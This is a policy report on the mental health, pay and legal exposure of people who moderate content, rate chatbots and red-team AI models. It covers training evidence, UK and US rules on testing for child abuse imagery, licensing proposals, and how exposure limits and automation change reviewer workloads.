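| Measure | First three months in the job | After 11 to 16 months | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secondary traumatic stress (10 to 50) | 20.2 | 21.2 | No |
| Burnout (10 to 50) | 16.9 | 18.0 | Yes, worse |
| Satisfaction from helping people (10 to 50) | 45.2 | 43.6 | Yes, worse |
| Resilience (0 to 40) | 35.7 | 34.9 | Yes, worse |

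These changes are small, and the scores are good considering that the moderators review graphic material. The paper describes the results as covering 18 months of participation, but that was the length of the survey period. Moderators had been in the job for an average of about two months at the first measurement and 13.6 months at the last, so the study would have missed any harm in the first few weeks.

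Without a comparison group, nobody can tell whether the programme kept moderators well or they would have been fine anyway. The researchers note that the moderators scored higher for resilience than ambulance staff and American soldiers in other studies. But TaskUs screens applicants, so its recruits may have been unusually resilient before the training.

Savio and colleagues argue that it would be unethical to deny some moderators the programme to create a control group. This objection is weaker because no one knows whether the programme works. TaskUs could instead start it at different sites at different times, in random order. Everyone would eventually get the training, and moderators still waiting for it could serve as the comparison.

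The evidence for counselling has a similar problem. In surveys, moderators who used their employer's services were often no less distressed than those who did not. According to OSHwiki, a wellbeing service reduced some of the harm at one company, but a survey taken at one time cannot show that the service had this effect.

Counselling can only help if workers trust it. One moderator told UNI Global Union that the company's therapist was "only there to assess if we're still fit to work". The unions want licensed therapists who are independent of the employer, and access to at least one 45-minute session a month. Facebook agreed to more frequent support when it settled a lawsuit by moderators, promising weekly coaching for those with daily exposure.

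OSHwiki and the unions also recommend debriefings, in which workers talk through what they have seen. The unions would make them compulsory after exposure to severe material, following the example of paramedics and police. However, a 2002 Cochrane review by Rose and colleagues found that a single debriefing session soon after a trauma did not prevent PTSD, and recommended an end to compulsory debriefing. Most of the trials it reviewed involved accident victims and patients rather than people who view disturbing material at work, but they are still a good reason for companies to keep debriefings voluntary.

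### Care after the job ends

Symptoms may appear or persist after a project has finished, when a worker has lost access to the company's counsellor. UNI Global Union wants support to continue for at least 24 months after the contract ends. OSHwiki also recommends follow-up but doesn't specify a duration.

Neither gives evidence that this would help former moderators in particular. But trauma-focused psychotherapy has reduced PTSD in many randomised trials with other patients, and there is no obvious reason it would fail for people who developed PTSD from material they saw on a screen. The evidence for treatment is therefore better than the evidence for most attempts at prevention.

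The main difficulty is deciding who pays. An outsourcing firm that promises two years of therapy may close after one, so the developer should set the money aside when it orders the work. Someone who worked for six weeks should get the same access to therapy as someone who stayed for two years, because any resulting illness may last just as long.

### Anthropic's safeguards in 2022

Anthropic combined several of these measures in an early red-teaming project, described in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. It recruited 324 American crowd workers, 307 through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and 17 through Upwork. Before designing the task, its researchers interviewed people who had worked on moderator safety at large technology companies.

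Anthropic gave red-teamers a specific warning about what they might see and told them to stay within their own tolerance for risk. It did not require them to attack any particular topic. It also suggested that they take breaks, set themselves time limits and alternate with less harmful tasks.

Anthropic gave the riskier task of reviewing other people's conversations only to Upwork workers, whom it knew better, and paid them at least $20 an hour. Before opening a conversation, they could preview the harmful text and choose to skip it. They also shared a Slack channel with the researchers, where they could ask questions and talk about things other than work.

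The red-teamers on Mechanical Turk had worse terms. Anthropic's advisers had recommended paying for time instead of output, but these workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations. Anthropic found that people could finish at least two sets an hour, so most could probably earn California's minimum wage of $15 an hour. But anyone who needed a walk after a disturbing answer wasn't paid for that time. Paying by the set also made the tests worse, because some workers used a template to produce many almost identical insults.

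Another weakness of letting people set their own limits was that a few could take on heavy workloads. About 50 workers made around 80% of the 38,961 attacks, an average of more than 600 each. Anthropic's paper doesn't mention a maximum number of attacks per worker, though some of these workers may have enjoyed the work and come to no harm. It also doesn't compare workers who had these safeguards with workers who lacked them.

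The paper asked other developers to help work out what protections red-teamers need. Recent public statements about protections are often much less specific. Scale AI, for instance, has mentioned opt-outs and wellness programmes. Meta says its moderators can blur images or view them in greyscale, but Lewitzka and colleagues found little detail about how or when they do so. To let outsiders judge its protections, a company would need to publish how many hours of distressing material people may review, whether it pays them for tasks they skip, and how many of them become ill.

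### What EU-OSHA and the unions recommend

OSHwiki's guidance, which is not legally binding, recommends that companies recognise content review as high-risk work. Besides limits, breaks and counselling, it suggests regular mental health assessments, managers trained to notice distress, and a clear way to pass on a disturbing item without penalty. It also recommends that workers help design the rules and algorithms that manage them.

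The article also says companies should make sure workers don't bypass safeguards to earn more or finish faster. That is sensible, but a company could take it as permission to discipline people for working too much. Paying by the hour would remove much of the reason to bypass safeguards.

UNI Global Union based its eight protocols on a survey of 206 moderators and interviews with more than forty workers in six countries. Four protocols cover exposure, productivity targets, training and psychological support. In the other four, the union demands secure jobs with living wages, elected safety committees, protection for migrants, and the right to organise. In June 2025, an alliance of moderators' unions put its demands to Meta, TikTok and OpenAI (Lomax, 2025, *African alliance tables protocols to safeguard moderators' mental health*).

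The unions' survey found half as many complaints about mental health among moderators who said they had adequate training. Training may have helped, but moderators who become ill may also be more likely to judge their training inadequate. The survey is better evidence of what moderators want. More than 80% said their employer needed to do more to support their mental health.

OSHwiki cites the unions' protocols, so the agreement between the two lists is not independent confirmation. Both lists were written mainly for content moderation. Gauthier and colleagues recommend extending moderators' protections to red-teaming, because red-teaming could combine repeated exposure with the same workplace pressures. The precaution is reasonable, but the argument for it rests on an analogy between the two kinds of work.

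### A minimum standard

The table lists what any company should provide for people who regularly review or provoke distressing material. "Tested" means an experiment found some benefit. "Analogy" means the evidence comes from surveys of moderators, from other professions or from patients. "Fairness" means companies should provide the protection even if it has no effect on anyone's health.

| Protection | Basis | Reason |
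|---|---|---|
| An honest description of the material before anyone accepts the job | Fairness | People can't consent to work that they don't know about |
| Hourly pay that continues when someone skips a task | Fairness | Otherwise people may be unable to afford to opt out |
| A preview or label for each task, with the right to skip it | Analogy | Anthropic used previews but did not test their effect |
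| Blurring that workers can adjust for each image | Tested | A slider improved positive emotions in one experiment with mock moderators |
| No more than one hour a day and five a week of the most disturbing material, with no speed targets | Analogy | Daily exposure is associated with distress, but the exact limits are a guess |
| Paid time to talk to colleagues | Analogy | Moderators who turn to colleagues report less distress |
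| Confidential counselling in paid time, independent of managers | Analogy | Worries about confidentiality are associated with worse health |
| Treatment for two years after the job ends, paid for by the developer | Analogy and fairness | Therapy works for other patients, and the developer benefited from the work |
| Elected safety representatives who can check that the company keeps its promises | Fairness | Workers should have a say in the risks they take |

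Only one of the nine items has passed an experimental test, and it doesn't help people who review text. The others are still worth adopting now, because paying someone for an hour of work doesn't need a trial to justify it, and most of the rest are unlikely to hurt anyone. Red-teamers should also be able to choose their topics and have time to step out of character, as Pendse and colleagues propose.

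The standard leaves out fixed filters, imaginary glass and resilience training. Companies may offer them to workers who like them, but shouldn't count them as a substitute for anything in the table. They are tempting substitutes because getting workers to cope better with the same material costs a company much less than reducing it.

Developers could improve the standard by testing it as they introduce it. For example, they could randomly assign reviewers to read distressing text for one hour five days a week or for two and a half hours two days a week. They would need to measure the reviewers' mental health before the first task and keep measuring it after they leave. Within a year or two, developers might know whether reviewers need shorter sessions or more days off.

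## Should some tests be reserved for authorised or qualified people?

Testing whether an AI system will produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM) can be a crime, so it makes sense to reserve that test for people the government has authorised. The UK passed a law in 2026 to allow this, but nobody appears to have been authorised yet. The EU will require high-risk AI systems to be overseen by competent people, but few reviewers or red-teamers do that kind of oversight. A general licence for distressing review work is harder to justify, and regulating the companies that order the work could bring most of the same benefits.

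### How a test becomes a crime

A red-teamer who gets an image generator to produce a sexual image of a child has found a serious fault, but has also created an illegal image.

In England and Wales, the Protection of Children Act 1978 makes it a crime to make an indecent photograph of a child. The Act also covers images that look like photographs, so it applies to a red-teamer who generates one with an AI model, even if the child does not exist. Possessing such an image is a separate crime.

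The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material (CSAM) online and gets it removed, warned in *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025) that testers could commit an offence by creating CSAM inadvertently. But the Court of Appeal held in *R v Smith and Jayson* (2002) that making such an image is a crime only if the act is deliberate and the person knows the image is, or is likely to be, indecent and of a child. Someone who asks for a picture of a beach and gets an illegal image is therefore fairly safe, but a red-teamer is at much greater legal risk because she typed the prompt to find out whether it would produce CSAM.

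A tester charged with possessing child sexual abuse material (CSAM) could argue that she had a legitimate reason, but this defence doesn't apply to making an image. The exceptions for making one are narrow and mostly concern criminal investigations, the intelligence agencies and the media regulator Ofcom. Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024) concluded that firms could not directly red-team for CSAM without risking prosecution.

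Developers have therefore relied on indirect tests. For example, they can check whether a generator will draw naked adults and whether it will draw children, then infer whether it could combine the two. This can overstate the risk, because a filter might reliably block the combination. It can also understate the risk, because a model that refuses to draw naked adults might still produce CSAM in response to a coded request.

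### The UK scheme

On 12 November 2025 the UK government announced that it would amend a bill to let chosen organisations run these tests lawfully. The bill already contained a narrower power to authorise tests for CSAM. In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, Hanson (2025) explained that the new version would also cover extreme pornography, intimate images made without consent, and advice on grooming children. Red-teamers who work only with text may therefore need authorisation too.

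The bill became the Crime and Policing Act 2026, and the testing provisions came into force across the UK on 29 June 2026. They allow the Secretary of State to create defences through regulations, which both Houses of Parliament must approve. The provisions do not make any test lawful without such regulations, and none appear to exist as of early December 2026, so a company that ran the test today would face the same legal danger as before.

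The Act lets the Secretary of State authorise any person or organisation and sets no minimum qualifications. The government's press release, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), gave AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as examples. In a written answer titled *Artificial Intelligence*, technology minister Narayan (2026) said the government would ensure that AI developers could test their models directly. But the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that evaluates advanced AI models, says in *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* that it expects ministers to authorise only "a small number of organisations". A start-up or a university laboratory may therefore have to keep using indirect tests.

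The Act doesn't specify whether authorising a company would protect everyone who works on its tests. The company's employees would presumably be covered, but someone hired through an outsourcing firm, like the contractors who posed as children for Meta, should get written confirmation before starting. The defence also covers only activities connected with testing, so it probably wouldn't protect people who label the resulting images to train a safety filter.

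The Act does not require safeguards for testers' mental health. It allows the government to attach conditions to an authorisation, withdraw it, charge fees and make breaching the conditions a crime punishable by a fine. Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister, promised "strict mandatory operational safeguards" in Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025). The government also said a group of experts would help design measures to prevent leaks and support researchers' wellbeing. Until it publishes the conditions, we can't tell whether they will include counselling or a limit on exposure.

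The conditions of authorisation could spare testers from seeing much of the material. Software could sort and delete the output, showing a person only the cases it can't classify. Authorised organisations should also run background checks, because some people might apply just to see the material.

AI-generated CSAM videos are increasing fast. The Internet Watch Foundation identified 3,443 in 2025, according to the government factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), and the factsheet's percentage increase implies that there were only 13 the year before. But it isn't clear how much of this material testing could prevent. AISI acknowledges that checks before release cannot fully stop misuse, especially of models that people can download and run on their own computers. An offender can retrain such a model on abuse images after it has passed every test. The Act also makes it an offence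 to possess a model adapted in this way, with a maximum sentence of five years, but the testing defence could let authorised organisations study these models.

### Testing within the law in the United States

Congress does not appear to have created a similar defence. US federal law prohibits computer-generated sexual images indistinguishable from images of a real child. A person who possesses fewer than three illegal images has a defence if they promptly destroy them or report them to the police. This could help someone who came across an image by accident, but not a red team that sent a generator thousands of prompts designed to produce such images.

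Some entirely invented images may be legal in the United States, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) that the government can't ban virtual images just for seeming to show children. But obscene images can still be illegal, and a tester can't know in advance whether a generator will reproduce a real child's face.

The most detailed recent advice comes from the industry. The Technology Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026) advises companies to test with lawful content and scenarios when they can't test for illegal content directly. Lawyers and child-safety specialists should help decide which risks a company can test directly and which need a substitute. Companies should also agree in advance on what staff will do if a test accidentally produces illegal content.

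Companies must report illegal output to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for such reports, or to the relevant authority elsewhere. The coalition has written a template companies can use to tell NCMEC that an image came from a test, so that investigators don't waste time looking for a suspect or victim. But reporting an image doesn't give the tester immunity from prosecution for making it.

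The coalition also warns against judging companies by the number of failures they report. Five hundred harmful outputs in 1,000 attempts is a far higher failure rate than 500 in 10 million. If regulators punished high numbers, companies would have a reason to hire less skilled testers. The guidance is weaker on testers' welfare, because it doesn't mention the distress this work may cause them.

A British authorisation would not protect anyone from American law. If a developer's authorised staff in London stored their test images on a server in Virginia, the company could still face prosecution in the United States. Developers that work in both countries would need to keep the tests in the UK or persuade Congress to pass a matching defence.

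### The EU's competence rule

The EU's AI Act sets standards for the people who oversee high-risk AI systems in use. The Act classes software that decides who gets a loan as high-risk, so under Article 26 a bank using it must assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

Article 14 requires the developer to design the system so that these people can understand its limits, notice when it goes wrong, avoid trusting it too readily, reject its output and stop it. They need authority as well as competence. A well-trained loan officer who needs a manager's permission to overrule the software can't oversee it effectively.

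These rules were due to begin in August 2026 for uses such as hiring, credit and policing, but a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027. They will apply to AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028.

Few of the workers who review or red-team chatbots will benefit. Contractors who rate ChatGPT's tone help OpenAI improve a product, but they do not oversee how a bank or hospital uses it. General chatbots are also not usually high-risk under the EU AI Act. Article 55 separately requires adversarial testing of the most capable general-purpose models, but sets no qualifications for the testers.

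The Act does not define "support", so it is unclear whether the term includes protection from psychological harm. The question matters for a few high-risk systems, such as software that ranks emergency calls by urgency. The person overseeing it may have to listen to dying callers. A worker who is exhausted or hardened to distress may miss the software's mistakes, so one could argue that effective oversight requires counselling and breaks.

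However, "support" more naturally means practical help, such as enough time, good information and backing from managers. Article 26 also lets employers organise their own resources when they arrange oversight, so it is hard to derive a right to counselling from one undefined word. Workplace safety law is a better basis for that claim, at least for employees, and the AI Act leaves employers' duties under other laws in place.

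### Should distressing work require a licence?

Governments could extend this approach by requiring a personal licence for anyone who regularly reviews distressing material or prompts AI systems to produce it. In the UK, security contractors who monitor cameras in public places already need a licence, which requires training and identity and criminal record checks. Direct employees who do the same job generally don't need one, although the footage is no less disturbing for them. A licence for AI work should depend on the material people handle, whether they are contractors or direct employees.

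Training is one of the best arguments for a licence. Ofcom found that reviewers with little experience may miss or misjudge harmful output, and a course could teach them what to look for, when to stop and how to report a problem. But a licence does not guarantee good work. *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato and colleagues, 2020) studied an online marketplace for home repairs and found that stricter licensing laws did not make customers more satisfied. A developer would learn more about reviewers by testing them on conversations that experts have already judged than by checking whether they have a certificate.

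A licence could also require health screening to keep out the people most likely to become ill, but nobody can identify them reliably. In *Mental health screening in armed forces before the Iraq war*, Rona and colleagues (2006) studied British military personnel who had answered mental health questionnaires before the war, and concluded that screening would not have reduced later illness.

Even a fairly good test would turn away many people who would have been fine. Suppose 50 of 1,000 applicants would develop PTSD from the work, and the test flags 70% of them but also 20% of the others. It would flag 225 people, 190 of whom would not have developed PTSD.

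| | Turned away | Admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Would have become ill | 35 | 15 |
| Would have stayed well | 190 | 760 |

The test would exclude 225 people to protect 35, and 15 of those who passed would still become ill. It might also exclude people whose past experience of abuse makes them good at recognising it.

Tying a licence to someone's mental health can discourage them from seeking help. American pilots must hold a medical certificate to fly, and in a survey of 3,765 pilots by Hoffman and colleagues (2022), 56% reported avoiding health care in some way for fear of losing their certificate. The pilots chose whether to take part, so the true share may be lower. A reviewer who starts having nightmares should be able to see a therapist without risking every job in her field. An assessment whose results go only to the worker would let her make an informed decision without this risk.

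Licensing could do more good by creating records of exposure to distressing text. In the UK, contractors who work with radiation at several sites carry a passbook that records their dose, so that each new employer knows how much they have already received. A red-teamer who works for three platforms has nothing similar, so each platform could keep to a daily limit while her total exposure reached three times that limit. Distressing text has no unit of dose, but recording hours and subject matter would be a reasonable start. Platforms might use the record to reject people with high totals, so they should see only whether a red-teamer has time left under the limit.

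The last benefit is accountability, because a regulator could take away the licence of a reviewer who leaked private conversations or falsified ratings. But reviewers rarely set their own quotas or choose their own material, so a personal licence would put most of the legal risk on the people with the least control over the work.

A licence would be a barrier for workers even if it were easy to get. Someone who needs money this week can't wait two months for a certificate, and a worker in Nairobi might need separate ones for British, American and European clients. If workers had to pay for the course, the poorest would be least able to afford it.

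Independent researchers often look for faults that a developer would prefer not to publicise, and established companies could use their influence over licensing rules to keep them out. In 2023, David Thiel of Stanford University found links to CSAM in LAION-5B, a public dataset that developers used to train image generators. He used software that compares digital fingerprints of images, and outside organisations confirmed more than a thousand cases. A badly drafted licensing requirement might have stopped him, although his method avoided much of the exposure to abusive material that the requirement would have been meant to limit.

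Registering the companies that order distressing work would therefore be better. A registered company would have to pay for training, keep exposure records and answer for its contractors' working conditions, and a regulator could stop it from ordering such work if it broke the rules. Workers could start once they had finished the paid training. Researchers who test models on their own initiative, without paying anyone else to do it, would not need to register.

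Testing for CSAM is the exception, because testers need legal permission even if the company treats them well. Ministers should publish the criteria for authorisation, give reasons for refusals and allow appeals. They should also authorise at least some organisations that neither build AI models nor depend on developers for money, so that AI companies are not the only judges of their own safeguards.

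## What happens to oversight when fewer people may do the work?

A developer can protect reviewers without running short of them. If nobody may spend more than 40 hours a month on distressing material, the developer needs extra reviewers only when such material makes up more than a quarter of the work. Losing a whole group of reviewers whose judgements differ from everyone else's is a bigger risk to quality. Handing the work to AI systems reduces how much distressing material people read, but the few reviewers who remain may be left with the most distressing material.

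### How many reviewers would a limit require?

Suppose a developer wants people to review 100,000 conversations a month, at three minutes each. That takes 5,000 hours, so 32 people working 160 hours a month could do it. If every conversation were distressing and nobody could spend more than 40 hours a month on such material, the developer would need 125 people.

Most batches of real conversations are a mixture, and reviewers can spend the rest of their month on the harmless ones. The table shows how many reviewers the developer would need for different mixtures. The 20-hour column is close to the unions' proposal of five hours a week.

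| Share of conversations that are distressing | Hours of distressing material | Reviewers with no limit | With a 40-hour limit | With a 20-hour limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 250 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 10% | 500 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 25% | 1,250 | 32 | 32 | 63 |
| 50% | 2,500 | 32 | 63 | 125 |
| 100% | 5,000 | 32 | 125 | 250 |

Needing more reviewers does not always mean paying for more hours. If 125 people each spend 40 hours a month on violent text and 120 hours on other useful work, the developer's extra costs are mainly for recruitment and training. If it has no other work for them but guarantees full-time pay, it pays for 20,000 hours and uses 5,000. At $15 an hour, the median wage in the American survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, the monthly wage bill would rise from $75,000 to $300,000, or from 75 cents to $3 per conversation.

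The developer could avoid this by offering each person only 40 hours a month, but $600 a month is too little to live on. Combining exposure limits with secure contracts is therefore cheap for a company with varied work and expensive for an outsourcing firm that labels only violent text. Developers could help by ordering batches that mix violent text with other material.

The calculation assumes that someone can sort the conversations before a reviewer opens them, and that three minutes is enough. Some protections also slow people down. Park and colleagues found that moderators took longer when software had softened hateful comments. If each distressing conversation took four minutes instead of three, the number of reviewers in the bottom row would rise from 125 to 167.

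A limit on hours also does little to limit how many conversations a person reads if the pace changes. Someone who spends three minutes on each conversation reads 800 in 40 hours. At 30 seconds each, the slower end of the range Spence and DeMarco give for content moderators' decisions, she would read 4,800.

These are all estimates, because hardly anyone has tried such limits. Only 1% of the American respondents had a timed cap on sensitive work.

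The effect of age limits on capacity is even less certain. Most data platforms already officially exclude minors, so enforcing the rule would remove only the minors who work there anyway. Nobody knows how many there are. Chinese labelling firms that depend on student interns might lose more workers, but if minors could still do harmless tasks, the firms would lose them only for distressing ones.

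### Do better conditions produce better reviews?

Many reviewers believe their working conditions make them less accurate. In the American survey, 69% of respondents had target times for their tasks, and more than half of those respondents said the targets were often too short to do the task accurately. A Telus worker described having five paid minutes to check whether a YouTube video broke the rules, even if the video lasted three hours. In the same survey, 46% of respondents said they received tasks without adequate training at least several times a week.

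AWU-CWA and TechEquity also report that until late 2024, Google's raters passed an answer to someone else if they lacked the expertise to judge it. Google then changed its rules and encouraged them to rate the parts they understood. A rater without medical training might therefore approve the clear style of an answer that recommends a dangerous dose. However, the survey recorded workers' opinions and did not test whether their ratings were accurate.

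Research on other kinds of labelling supports them. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of ways to measure agreement between labellers, reports that tight deadlines encourage superficial judgements and that long sessions without breaks make responses more variable. Rushed workers may even agree more often, because they take the same shortcut. Several hurried reviewers might all mark a reply about suicide as safe because it ends with a helpline number. A developer that checked quality only by comparing reviewers' answers would miss the mistake.

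Fatigue shows up in the pattern of labels too. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people who labelled the sentiment of texts in batches. On average, they gave the same label about 1.4 to 1.5 times in a row at first and 1.7 to 1.9 times by the sixth and seventh batches, while agreement between them fell. They may have been labelling without much thought, but three people are too few to generalise from, and one of them showed the pattern only weakly.

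Repeated exposure can also change what reviewers believe. *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect* (Lin, Savio and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 199 moderators at TaskUs, most of them in India and the Philippines. The moderators rated how interesting 16 headlines about COVID-19 were, then later judged the accuracy of those headlines and 32 new ones. They judged 48.5% of the repeated headlines to be true, compared with 45.3% of the new ones, and the effect was similar for true and false headlines.

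In a second experiment, some moderators judged the headlines' accuracy from the start, and this removed the effect for false headlines. People who review AI output may also start to believe a false claim after reading it in dozens of well-written replies. Asking them to consider whether each reply is true would be an easy precaution, although nobody has tested it on people who rate chatbots.

Secure contracts should improve reviews by keeping experienced people. The American respondents had been with their employer for a median of one year, and only 21% had stayed for more than three. But long service may harm reviewers. In *Awe Versus Aww* (Cook, 2022), more than 300 experienced moderators judged 200 invented posts, and those who had moderated for longer had a worse experience. Spence and colleagues, however, found no link between time in the job and distress in their anonymous survey. The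 safest course is to keep people employed for years but move them regularly between distressing and harmless work.

Protections could also reduce quality if the budget stays the same. In *RE for AI in Practice* (2025), one person who prepares data for self-driving cars reported that manual checks were cut from 10% to 5% when money was short, which let errors through. A developer that pays for shorter shifts by dropping second readings might protect its reviewers but get worse labels.

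### Reviewers who let AI do the reviewing

OpenAI can pay for human judgement and not get it, because some contractors use AI to do the work. Some have been dismissed for this, and one contractor told Cox that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught". Another, who had lost the job, said "I just needed a little boost" and described feeling no joy in the work.

We can't tell from a few interviews how common this is. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a study in which 34% of participants on Prolific, a platform that recruits people for research, admitted using language models to answer open-ended questions. The share may be lower for ratings, because clicking a score takes less effort than writing an answer.

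Nobody appears to have compared chatbot use among contractors in secure and insecure jobs, so it is unclear whether insecure work is to blame. A short deadline does give a contractor a reason to use a chatbot. Higher pay could make people more careful about losing the job, or it could attract people who plan to automate it.

Losing some anonymous crowd workers might do little harm to quality. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) gave 165 American crowd workers labelling tasks based on published papers. The workers agreed with other human labellers less than AI models did, despite measures to stop the workers from using AI. A smaller, trained staff may therefore do better than a large crowd at tasks with clear definitions. Safety judgements are different because reviewers may disagree for good reasons.

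### Whose judgement would developers lose?

*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) examined how people's backgrounds affect their safety judgements by having 637 adults rate how harmful they found AI-generated images. The researchers recruited similar numbers of people from each of 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity. They compared pairs of groups by the probability that someone in one group gave a higher harm score than someone in the other, where 50% means no difference.

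| Comparison | Probability of a higher harm score |
|---|---|
| Women compared with men | 55% |
| Black raters compared with white raters | 57% |
| Aged 18 to 27 compared with 44 and over | 50.3% |

These differences were modest, and age hardly mattered. The researchers deliberately chose images that trained raters had disagreed on, so the results don't show how often people would differ over ordinary output.

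Age matters much more for which chatbot people prefer. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 British and American adults talk to two chatbots at once and choose between them. A model's rank among the 28 tested shifted by an average of 2.8 places between age groups, compared with 1.5 between political groups and 1.3 between ethnic groups. One model came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. When asked which chatbot was better on trust, ethics and safety, participants called it a tie 65% of the time, so we may learn little about harm from a preference survey. All three researchers work at Prolific, which benefits if developers recruit more varied raters.

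Neither study included minors, so the loss from excluding them is an inference. Without them, developers probably learn less about which answers teenagers like. There is less reason to expect a 17-year-old to judge harm very differently from a 20-year-old. Adults can also label what teenagers have already written. They did this for *YouthSafe* (2025), a safety test built partly from teenagers' chat logs, though the teenagers might have chosen different labels.

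Excluding a culture could do more damage. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) found that in six of eight sets of safety ratings, raters' cultural background helped to predict their ratings even after controlling for demographic characteristics such as age and gender.

They then sorted countries into four groups by whether people's values were more traditional or secular, and whether they emphasized survival (economic and physical security) or self-expression more. They called an item culturally sensitive if exactly one group would probably judge it unsafe. For example, all five raters from countries with traditional, self-expressive values found an angry comment about the Roman Catholic Church harmful, but none of the eight from countries with secular, self-expressive values did.

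Saakyan and colleagues found that about 10% of items were culturally sensitive in most of the datasets, but only about 3% were when they required more certainty. The 10% is a share of all items, including safe ones, and it combines the items that only one of the four groups would flag. So they aren't quite right to conclude that a lack of cultural diversity could lead developers to miss roughly 10% of unsafe items.

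The effect of excluding one group depends on which group. In the paper's counts for the four largest datasets it could compare, leaving out a single group would miss between 0.2% and 10.8% of items. The highest figure comes from 990 chatbot conversations rated by people in the United States and India. Raters from the group of countries that includes India were the only ones to flag 107 of them, while the American group was the only one to flag 23.

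If secure contracts or licences led a developer to move this work from India to California, it could lose variety in its workers' backgrounds as well as cheap labour. No study has followed a developer through such a move. Exposure limits could increase that variety by requiring larger teams, because a team of 125 has room for more backgrounds than a team of 32.

Recruiting varied reviewers also achieves little if the developer takes a majority vote. If one group in four finds an answer dangerous, the other three will outvote it. Developers need to look at each group's ratings separately and decide whether the minority has noticed a danger or merely has different tastes.

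### Do specialists remove the hazardous work?

Developers increasingly pay for expertise. In 2023 Google began building a team of "super raters", including writers, teachers and people with advanced degrees. The outsourcing firm GlobalLogic eventually hired as many as 2,000 of them, according to *Over 200 Google AI raters laid off* (Goreja, 2025), which summarises a WIRED investigation. *Humans in the machine* (Bianet, 2026) describes coders, lawyers and investment bankers who train AI models through platforms such as Mercor and Surge, sometimes for more than $150 an hour.

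Better pay has not made these jobs secure. GlobalLogic paid the super raters it hired directly $28 to $32 an hour, while those hired through subcontractors earned $18 to $22 for the same work. More than 200 contractors on Google's projects lost their jobs without warning in 2025. Some thought they were let go because they had complained about pay and conditions. Google said that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors, as the employers, were responsible for working conditions.

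Companies don't always use the expertise they recruit. One worker with a PhD told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the employer had wanted biology experts but gave them the same tasks as everyone else.

Specialists could make some distressing work safer. A psychiatrist may be better prepared to read conversations about suicide, and may need to read fewer of them to find a chatbot's mistakes, but no one has measured whether using specialists reduces exposure. A degree in law or physics doesn't prepare people for this kind of material, and a well-paid specialist who has to read about child abuse still needs protection.

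But most specialists do different work. A lawyer who corrects a chatbot's contracts doesn't replace the person who labels descriptions of rape, so the growth of the specialist market doesn't show that hazardous work is disappearing. It may draw attention to the best-paid workers while others continue to do the most distressing tasks under non-disclosure agreements. The annotators in Nairobi who watched intimate footage from Meta's smart glasses were doing this kind of work in 2026.

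We can only infer whether hazardous work has shifted to less visible workers, because developers don't publish who reviews which material. They could settle the question by reporting how many hours employees, outsourced staff and platform workers each spend reviewing distressing material in each country.

### What can AI systems take over?

AI can already do much of the attacking in red-teaming. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes how Google used some Gemini models to attack its chatbot and others to judge the answers, alongside human red-teaming. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (2025), an overview of red-teaming methods, notes that the cost of human testing limits how many different attacks a developer can try. A model can try thousands of versions of a request at lower cost.

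*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) found that automated attacks also usually had higher success rates than manual ones on a set of challenges, especially when the task required systematic searching. People sometimes did better when the task needed a creative idea. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of automation, because people who know how to automate an attack may be more skilled to begin with, but there is still little reason to pay someone to type hundreds of variations on a threat.

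Judging the answers is harder to hand over to AI models. Saakyan and colleagues tested whether four models could predict how raters from each cultural group would judge an item. On the dataset with all four groups, the models did not consistently beat a program that always answered "unsafe". The models were small, and stronger ones may do better. Until someone shows that they do, developers shouldn't replace the people they have excluded with an AI model.

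The researchers had more success using models to flag items on which cultures might disagree, so that people could check them. The better model scored 0.72 on F1, a measure that rises when a model finds more of the right items and raises fewer false alarms. Flagging every item in a balanced test like theirs would score about 0.67, so this is a small improvement.

People who check an AI system's verdicts may not judge them independently. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment in which 410 people labelled texts, some of them with suggestions from an AI model. The suggestions made people more confident but no faster, and moved their labels towards the model's. When the researchers used these labels to grade AI models, some F1 scores rose by as much as 0.56. A developer could therefore overestimate its AI rater's accuracy because the human checkers had copied its labels.

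### Fewer people, worse cases

Automation can reduce total exposure while increasing exposure for each remaining reviewer. Suppose 20,000 of the developer's 100,000 monthly conversations are distressing. Software now screens them all first and passes on the 10,000 that are hardest for it to judge, of which 8,000 are distressing. A reviewer still needs three minutes to read each one.

| | People review everything | Software reviews first |
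|---|---|---|
| Conversations that people read | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Hours they spend on distressing material | 1,000 | 400 |
| Reviewers needed, with no exposure limit | 32 | 4 |
| Distressing hours per reviewer each month | 31 | 100 |

In total, people now spend 60% less time on distressing material, which is a benefit. But each of the four remaining reviewers spends more than three times as long on it as before, and four out of five conversations they open are distressing. If each reviewer were limited to 40 hours a month, the developer would need ten reviewers instead of four.

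These figures are invented, and no developer appears to have published real ones. The surveys of moderators link daily exposure to distress, which suggests that the four would be at greater risk than the original 32, but nobody has followed reviewers through such a change.

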